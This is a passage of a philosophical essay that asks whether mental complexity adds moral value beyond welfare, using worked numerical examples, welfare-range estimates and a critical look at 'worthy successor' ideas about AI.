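The English philosopher Alfred North Whitehead gave complexity a larger role in experience. In *Process and Reality* (1929), he held that the intensity of an experience depends on contrast, meaning differences held together in one experience instead of cancelling each other out. A mourner who laughs at a story about her dead brother feels grief and affection at once, and each feeling intensifies the other. If the elements clash or are all alike, the experience is less intense. Whitehead's contrast resembles Nozick's organic unity, but Whitehead applied the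 idea to feeling.

If Whitehead was right, complexity makes experience possible and also makes some experiences stronger. But a toothache can fill your whole mind even though it contains very little contrast. Whitehead could reply that he meant depth rather than force, and that a toothache is forceful without being deep. Depth isn't always welcome either. A prisoner whose torturer speaks to him tenderly may suffer more because the voice contrasts with the pain.

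### Threshold, part and more is better

The claim that conscious life requires complexity can support three different judgements about value. On the threshold reading, a being needs a certain amount of complexity before its life can be good or bad at all, and any further complexity makes no difference in itself. On the part reading, complexity is part of the good thing, as a set-up is part of a joke. On the more-is-better reading, any added complexity makes a mind more valuable, even if its welfare stays the same.

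Someone who accepts the threshold reading can still be indifferent between two minds that both meet the threshold. A conversation needs at least two people, but adding another thousand rarely improves it. The part reading doesn't imply that more complexity is better either, since a joke needs a set-up but doubling the set-up's length may ruin it.

Suppose a mind needs 20 units of complexity to be conscious. The table shows what three minds would be worth if further complexity made no difference, if each 100 units added one unit of value, or if complexity multiplied the value of welfare.

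| Mind | Welfare | Complexity | Threshold only | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and happy | 10 | 100 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Complex and happy | 10 | 2,000 | 10 | 30 | 200 |
| Complex and miserable | −10 | 2,000 | −10 | 10 | −200 |

All three ways of counting are compatible with the claim that consciousness requires complexity. If the value of complexity is added to that of welfare, a miserable mind becomes good to create once it is complex enough, which looks too much like a defence of the torture system. Multiplying welfare by complexity avoids this, but then more complexity is worse for a miserable mind, so more isn't always better. Multiplying may also count the same thing twice, because if a complex mind feels its joys more intensely, its welfare is already higher.

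Defenders of the more-is-better reading therefore need at least two more premises. The first is that complexity beyond the minimum keeps increasing something about consciousness, and the second is that this increase is good even when the mind's welfare is no higher. Integrated information theory appears to support the first premise, because Φ has no upper limit. But if a higher Φ made a mind more valuable, an idle grid with enough gates would be worth more than Haydn.

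One of Aaronson's readers wondered whether Tononi would rather watch someone destroy a grid or a living cerebellum. Another answered that a grid aware only of empty space couldn't suffer, so its consciousness might not matter morally. Barrett and colleagues note that Tononi's theory has not yet explained the capacity for suffering, which is a serious gap for anyone who hopes to use it to measure value.

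Defenders could instead use the complexity of an experience's structure, on which the grid scores very low. This measure is much closer to what people admire in a mind. It would rank Haydn above the grid, but it would also rank the creature with the intricate pattern of faint tingles above the oyster with its equally pleasant warmth. Persuading anyone who sees no reason to prefer the tingles would take an argument from outside the science of consciousness.

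## Choosing which minds to create

Choosing between two equally happy minds isolates the value of complexity, but anyone who could really create minds would have to guess how happy each would be and whether it would feel anything at all. They would also have limited resources. Suppose they could make either a thousand simple minds that feel a steady, mild pleasure or ten complex minds that make plans, have friends, understand themselves and enjoy life much more.

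### Where complexity already counts

Complexity affects each of the factors people usually consider when comparing possible minds: how likely each mind is to be conscious, how good or bad its life could be, how badly it might suffer, whether it has aims of its own, whether it adds variety, and how much it costs.

Brian Tomasik points out in *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?* (Reducing Suffering) that even if consciousness depends on a single crucial ability, a more complex brain is more likely to have it. In that case, complexity is evidence of something else we care about.

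Complexity can also be a cause of welfare. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) cites an account on which the best achievements meet difficult goals through plans that divide into ever more intricate smaller plans. If such achievements make a life better, their intricacy has already raised our estimate of a complex mind's welfare. Complexity could either increase or reduce suffering. A complex mind can dread next week's operation, but it can also tell itself that the pain will soon be over.

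*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026) gives AI systems a rough score that takes agency into account. A system gets one to three points for each of five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an open-ended environment, the ability to learn and change, and flexible intelligence. Shiller squares the total because he thinks the traits strengthen one another, so a system with 10 points counts as about twice as "minded" as one with 7. He warns that more digital minds may not mean more welfare at stake. Still, it would be hard to score highly on all five traits without a complicated mind.

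The Saturation View gives us a reason to create complex minds because there are more ways to be complex than to be simple. But a more complex mind takes more resources to build and run, which usually counts against creating it.

A separate bonus for complexity may therefore reward the same thing twice. If a teacher gives marks for evidence and argument, then adds marks for length because long essays tend to contain more evidence, she counts the evidence twice, unless she thinks length is good even when it adds no evidence or argument. Similarly, a bonus for complexity makes sense only if complexity is good even when it makes no difference to consciousness, welfare, agency or variety.

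### A thousand simple minds or ten complex ones

With invented numbers, we can see how large the bonus would have to be. Suppose each simple mind has a 30 percent chance of being conscious and, if it is, a welfare of 1. Each complex mind has a 90 percent chance and a welfare of 20. The expected welfare of each option is the number of minds multiplied by the probability and the welfare:

Simple minds: 1,000 × 0.3 × 1 = 300

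Complex minds: 10 × 0.9 × 20 = 180

In expectation, a complex mind has as much welfare as 60 simple ones, but it costs as much as 100.

Now suppose the simple option has a complexity score of 1 and the complex option has a score of 61. The complex minds are 60 points ahead on complexity and 120 units behind on welfare, so they are the better choice only if a point of complexity is worth more than 2 units of welfare. Choosing them would sacrifice a lot for complexity alone, since 120 units is the expected welfare of 400 of the thousand simple minds.

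These scores apply to each group as a whole. If the simple minds are copies of one another with a complexity of 1 each, their combined complexity is about 1 on the global conception that Vidal and Delahaye describe. Ten unrelated complex minds with a complexity of 6.1 each have a combined complexity of 61. But if we score each mind separately and add the scores, the simple minds total 1,000, and a bonus for complexity increases their lead. People who want the bonus to favour complex minds therefore have to defend a way of counting complexity as well as how much weight it should get.

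Without any bonus, changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Input | Starting value | The complex minds win if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the simple minds are conscious | 0.3 | below 0.18 |
| Welfare of a simple mind | 1 | below 0.6 |
| Chance that the complex minds are conscious | 0.9 | no possible value |
| Welfare of a complex mind | 20 | above 33.3 |
| Number of complex minds | 10 | 17 or more |

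Even if the complex minds were certain to be conscious, their total would rise only to 200. The chance that the simple minds are conscious matters much more and is harder to estimate. The difference between a 30 percent chance and a 15 percent chance reverses the ranking, and no existing test could detect that difference.

The averages also don't show the risk of creating no conscious minds. If all the simple minds share a design, they are probably either all conscious or all unconscious, so there is a 70 percent chance that none are conscious. If the complex minds also share a design, a cautious person might prefer a 90 percent chance of 200 units to a 30 percent chance of 1,000.

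The choice also depends on how we weigh suffering. Suppose one mind in ten, of either kind, turns out to be as miserable as the others are happy. Both totals fall by a fifth, to 240 and 144, and the simple minds are still the better choice. Shulman and Bostrom describe a view on which we have strong reasons not to create miserable lives and no reason to create happy ones. On that view the complex minds are the better choice, because their expected misery is 18 units, compared with 30 for the simple minds. Someone who also thinks that one being's agony is worse than the same amount of suffering spread thinly over twenty might switch back to the simple minds.

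### Welfare ranges

Real estimates are much less certain than these invented numbers. The most thorough attempt is *Welfare Range Estimates*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which compares eleven farmed species with humans. A creature's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst welfare it can have at a given time. The researchers assume that welfare consists of pleasure and pain, so an animal's welfare range depends on how intense its pleasures and pains can be.

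Nobody can measure the intensity of a pig's pain directly, so the researchers began with theories of what pleasure and pain are for, such as signaling to an animal how good or bad something is and helping it choose and learn. They then searched the scientific literature for more than a hundred traits that might show how well each species does these things. The traits concern the complexity of its concepts and decisions and the richness of its emotions.

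The researchers combined the results in several models and adjusted them for the chance that each species can feel anything. They also partially adjusted for how fast a light must flicker before an animal sees it as steady, since this may indicate how quickly the animal's experience runs. The human range is 1.

| Species | Median estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005–1.031 |
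| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002–0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004–1.471 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0–0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0–0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0–1.149 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0–0.073 |

The researchers rightly call their figures placeholders. Taken at face value, the medians imply that fourteen bees have about as much welfare at stake at any moment as one person, and fourteen bees are far cheaper to keep. But the range for shrimp runs from nothing to more than a human's. The researchers also find it implausible that bees rank above salmon, but they left the result alone because they had no principled way to change it. They recorded traits as simply present or absent, although many come in degrees.

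These estimates treat complexity as evidence of how intensely an animal can feel. Someone who included them in the sum and then gave pigs a bonus for having more complex minds than silkworms might count some of the same traits twice.

The estimates also depend on the assumption that only pleasure and pain matter to welfare. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that another theory would probably change the differences between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten, because pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on any plausible view. That is accurate enough for a rough idea, but the ranking in the decision above reverses if each complex mind's welfare is only two-thirds higher than we thought.

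The method can hardly be applied to AI systems. The philosopher Bob Fischer, a research manager at Rethink Priorities, calls the question "basically intractable given hedonism at this juncture". He says we have no reason to think that any state of an AI system is the same type of state as an animal's pleasure or pain. He thinks other theories of welfare might make the comparison possible.

### Counting neurons

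Weighting welfare by neuron count would be much simpler. Humans have about 86 billion neurons and chickens about 220 million, so a person's welfare would count about 390 times as much as a chicken's. The medians in the table give a ratio of about three to one.

In a report for Rethink Priorities, Adam Shriver examines three arguments for using neuron counts to judge how much animals matter. One is that animals with more neurons are more intelligent, and more intelligent animals matter more. But most of us don't think a clever adult's pain matters more than a child's. The link between neuron count and intelligence is also loose, since a brain's processing power depends on how its neurons connect, how far apart they are and how fast they fire.

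Another argument is that more neurons produce more consciousness, or stronger pleasures and pains. The evidence from human brains is inconsistent. In one study, people who were more sensitive to pain had a thicker cortex in a particular region, but other studies link more pain to less brain volume. Brain scans suggest that the pattern of activity matters more than the number of active neurons.

The remaining argument is that an animal needs a minimum number of neurons for each ability that matters morally, so a higher count suggests that it has more of these abilities. Shriver accepts the premise, but bees show that the inference is unreliable. They have very few neurons, yet they can recognise an object with one sense after learning it with another, and they appear to play. He argues that if an ability matters, it is better to test for it than to guess from the number of neurons. He would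 use neuron counts only as one of several inputs to an overall estimate.

Neuron counts measure size, not organized complexity, so a better measure of complexity might predict welfare more accurately. But Shriver's advice to test for the abilities themselves would still apply.

### Sentience in degrees

The sum treats a mind as either conscious or not, and expresses our doubt as a probability. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, argues that sentience comes in degrees, depending on the number and complexity of the mental operations that bear on a creature's wellbeing. He compares this to seeing a face in a cloud or a piece of toast, where two eyes and a mouth are enough. A simple program can likewise have a few of the features we associate with minds. He concludes that even existing programs that learn from rewards and penalties deserve a very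 small amount of moral concern.

He also argues from evolution. If sentience were all or nothing, at some point two completely unconscious parents would have had a fully conscious child, even though brains change very little from one generation to the next.

If the simple minds are 30 percent sentient, rather than 30 percent likely to be sentient, their total is still 300. But there is no longer a 70 percent chance that they feel nothing, which removes a good reason for a cautious person to choose the complex minds.

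In conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), Luke Muehlhauser objected that Tomasik's view amounts to "pan-everythingism about everything". If anything slightly like a mind is slightly conscious, then presumably anything slightly like a table is slightly a table, and we have learned nothing special about consciousness. Tomasik agreed that we ignore such borderline cases in ordinary conversation, but he thought they matter more to anyone trying to maximise something. This is a serious worry for someone choosing which minds to create, because if slightly sentient things require few enough resources, the highest total might come from making an enormous number of things that hardly qualify as minds.

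Tomasik is undecided about how much weight to give larger and more complex brains. To illustrate one side, he compares a man exercising to music with a snail given an electric shock. Each gets fifty pain signals, but the man barely notices the ones from his knee because they compete with 500 signals of pleasure. The snail has only five signals of pleasure, so the shock is terrible for it. This suggests that we should judge pain by its place in the creature's own life, but we can take that principle too far. Computer chips contain branch predictors, circuits that guess what the chip will have to do next. A wrong guess is, in a sense, the worst thing that can happen to such a circuit, yet it is trivial compared with the death of a zebra.

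Tomasik thinks brain size may matter more when we create a mind than when we injure one. Suppose a human brain is like a million insect-sized parts, and that on average a tenth of them are suffering. A punch might raise the number from 100,000 to 200,000, so it adds only 100,000 insects' worth of suffering. But ten minutes of ordinary human life would contain a million times as much suffering as ten minutes of an insect's life, if the insect also suffers a tenth of the time. Tomasik admits that the example is contrived. If it is right, we would underestimate how much good or harm we do by creating complex minds if we relied on the weights we use to compare injuries.

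Tomasik suspects that the wish to give complex systems more weight is partly aesthetic, and he thinks ethics should be about what matters to other organisms rather than what we find beautiful. He also disagrees with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who extends moral concern to informational objects in general. Tomasik might care more about a minnow than an ancient redwood, because the minnow is plausibly more sentient.

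### Many tiny minds or a few enormous ones

Shulman and Bostrom ask how quickly a mind's welfare grows with the resources it uses. We get the most welfare from vast numbers of tiny minds if welfare grows more slowly than resource use, and from a few giant minds if it grows faster.

To put this in symbols, suppose a mind that costs s has a welfare of sᵏ. A budget of R pays for R/s minds, so their total welfare is

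W = (R/s) × sᵏ = R × sᵏ⁻¹

A budget of 1,000 can create a thousand minds that cost 1 each, with a total welfare of 1,000, or ten minds that cost 100 each. If k is 0.5, the ten minds have a welfare of 10 each and 100 in total. If k is 1.5, they have 1,000 each and 10,000 in total. The size of the minds makes no difference to total welfare only when k is exactly 1. In the decision above, a complex mind costs 100 times as much as a simple one and has 20 times the welfare if both are conscious, so k is about 0.65.

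Nobody knows the value of k, or whether welfare follows a rule like this. *On Moral Scaling Laws* describes a case where k would be well above 1. If every combination of a brain's different parts contributes to experience, moral weight grows with the numbers of each kind of part multiplied together. With three kinds, ten times as many of each would give a thousand times the weight. But each combination might matter less in a larger brain, which would lower k.

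*Experience Size* suggests another way for larger minds to have more welfare. It argues that experiences differ in size as well as intensity, and that a theory based on pleasure should count both. For example, warmth all over the body may be no more intense than warmth in one hand, but there seems to be more of it. If so, a larger mind could have more pleasure without feeling it more intensely, and that extra pleasure would already count towards its welfare.

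Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient. Even if they were, a human brain might not be the best design, because a lot of it seems to have little to do with how aware we are. Much of the cortex processes detailed images, for instance, but blind people can be just as aware as people with excellent eyesight. A designer might therefore remove a lot of complexity without reducing anyone's welfare.

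They call a being that is better than any human at turning resources into welfare a "super-beneficiary". *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that they seem to conflate such a being with a large population, because one of their reasons for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds could become very numerous. A population can outweigh us even if none of its members does. In the decision above, the simple minds win as a group, although no single one has much at stake.

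On some theories of welfare, a mind could need few resources and still be perfectly well off. Shulman and Bostrom note that if welfare consists in getting what one wants, we could design a mind that wants only for there to be at least fourteen stars. People who find this mind's life poor may feel that it is too simple. They may also doubt that getting what it wants does the mind any good, and a more complicated wish about the stars would hardly remove that doubt.

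### Four rules

After estimating welfare as well as we can, we could treat complexity itself in four ways.

| Rule | Choice in the example |
|---|---|
| Complexity breaks ties | Simple minds |
| Only minds above a threshold count | Complex minds if the simple ones fall below it, otherwise simple minds |
| Complexity is one good to weigh against others | Complex minds if a point is worth more than 2 units |
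| Complexity is no separate criterion | Simple minds |

An argument that Tomasik attributes to Robert Wiblin is close to the tie-breaker. Mouse+ has the same brain as a mouse plus extra machinery, and can do everything the mouse can and more, so perhaps the extra features should count for something. But people may prefer Mouse+ because they assume the machinery lets it enjoy more, in which case the two aren't tied on welfare. The tie-breaker is also an odd compromise, because if complexity has some value of its own, it is hard to see why it should never outweigh even the tiniest difference in welfare.

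The threshold rule matches the threshold reading of the constitutive claim. Tomasik considers it as a way to exclude branch predictors while treating all real minds equally, but he finds it less attractive than a gradually rising weight because it gives absurd results at the boundary. In the example, a slight change in the simple minds' complexity could take their total from 300 to zero. The threshold may also be redundant. If we want one because nothing below it is conscious, the 30 percent probability already accounts for our doubt about whether the simple minds reach it.

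Vidal and Delahaye measure all intrinsic value by complexity, rather than treating it as one good among several. Others come close to the weighted rule through the idea of moral status. The philosopher David DeGrazia has discussed, but not endorsed, a sliding scale of status based on cognitive, emotional and social complexity. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that a being's interests should count for more the higher its status, which depends on its psychological capacities. If the complex minds had twice the status of the simple ones, their total would rise from 180 to 360 and exceed that of the simple minds. But Kagan gives weight to particular capacities, and a mind could be complex without having them.

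Rethink Priorities applies the last rule, which it calls unitarianism. Equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them, and complexity matters only as evidence about consciousness and welfare. This avoids counting complexity twice, and a genius's pain matters no more than equal pain in anyone else. The drawback, as in the oyster example, is that enough mild contentment can outweigh Haydn's life.

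### Not knowing which rule is right

Someone unsure about these rules could weigh each by how likely it is to be right. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that complexity has no value of its own, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a point of complexity is worth 5 units. A point is then worth half a unit on average, and she should still choose the simple minds. If she instead thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a point is worth 30 units, the average is 3, and she should choose the complex minds even though she is almost sure that their complexity has no value of its own.

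Averaging over moral theories has the general problem that an unlikely theory can determine the result if it puts enough at stake. Shulman and Bostrom discuss this problem for a future that contains both humans and super-beneficiaries. Some ways of handling uncertainty imply that we should spend everything on creating super-beneficiaries even if we think this is probably not the best use of resources. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible that we should set something aside for existing people, even if giving everything to super-beneficiaries would probably be better.

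"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" suggests giving 99.99 percent of resources to super-beneficiaries, digital minds that gain far more welfare from resources than humans do, and 0.01 percent to humans. Someone who cares only about total welfare would find this about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary humans might find it more than 90 percent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world so rich that even a tiny share would be a fortune.

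A similar compromise in our example would be to make 900 simple minds and one complex one. Their expected welfare is 288, or 96 percent of the maximum. This should please someone who thinks the world needs at least one complex mind, or who values variety. It offers much less to someone who values every point of complexity equally, for whom the tenth complex mind would add as much value as the first.

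### Giving way to a greater mind

Some people think a greater mind should eventually take over from humanity. Daniel Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, has a series on the "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence that would deserve to steer the future. Unlike the choice between the ten minds and the thousand, creating such a successor would affect people who already exist. They would lose control of their future and might not survive.

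Supporters of such a change sometimes say that complexity is what really has value, since brains, societies and nearly everything else we care about are complicated. In an online dispute about these proposals, a critic replied that every precise version of this idea makes something absurd the ideal. Kolmogorov complexity is highest for pure randomness. Entropy, a physicist's measure of disorder, is highest when everything has dispersed into a cloud of gas. Its opposite, negentropy, is highest in a frozen universe where nothing moves. In the critic's view, "intelligence" only seems safer because nobody can define it precisely enough to work out what maximizing it would produce.

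Logical depth isn't on the critic's list, and it at least rules out random noise. But a computer could spend a billion years producing a logically deep string of digits that nobody would read, and few people would want to give up their place to such a string.

Faggella calls the thing worth increasing "potentia". One of his defenders in the dispute understood it as an open-ended growth in the complexity of life that respects individual human beings, not as a quantity to maximize. This sounds much better than a cloud of gas, but largely because it includes respect for individuals, which isn't a kind of complexity.

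The same critic imagined someone who wants to replace real forests with plastic ones that are even greener. Another participant answered that we could certainly improve a forest, and described one with trees the size of redwoods, natural handholds for climbing, glowing mushrooms and no ticks. Most people would probably love to visit it. Nobody in the dispute suggested adding new species of tick, although that would make the forest more complex.

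A successor's complexity also seems less important than whether it feels anything. In a conversation published by NonZero Newsletter (2026), Faggella and the writer Robert Wright discussed whether AI sentience matters. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) of a technologically advanced society, which he compared to a Disneyland without children, with structures far more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today but nobody conscious in it.

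If unfelt structure can be good for its own sake, as Nozick, Vidal and Delahaye believe, this society could be a great success. In the example, its equivalent would be the ten complex minds with no chance of being conscious. Their expected welfare would be zero, but they would keep their 61 points for complexity. Anyone who thinks a point is worth more than 5 units of welfare would have to prefer them to the thousand contented minds.

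Defenders of complexity can avoid this by giving points only to conscious minds. The original decision barely changes, since the ten complex minds would win if a point were worth more than about 2.2 units, rather than more than 2. But defenders would have to give up the claim that structure is good whether or not anyone experiences it.
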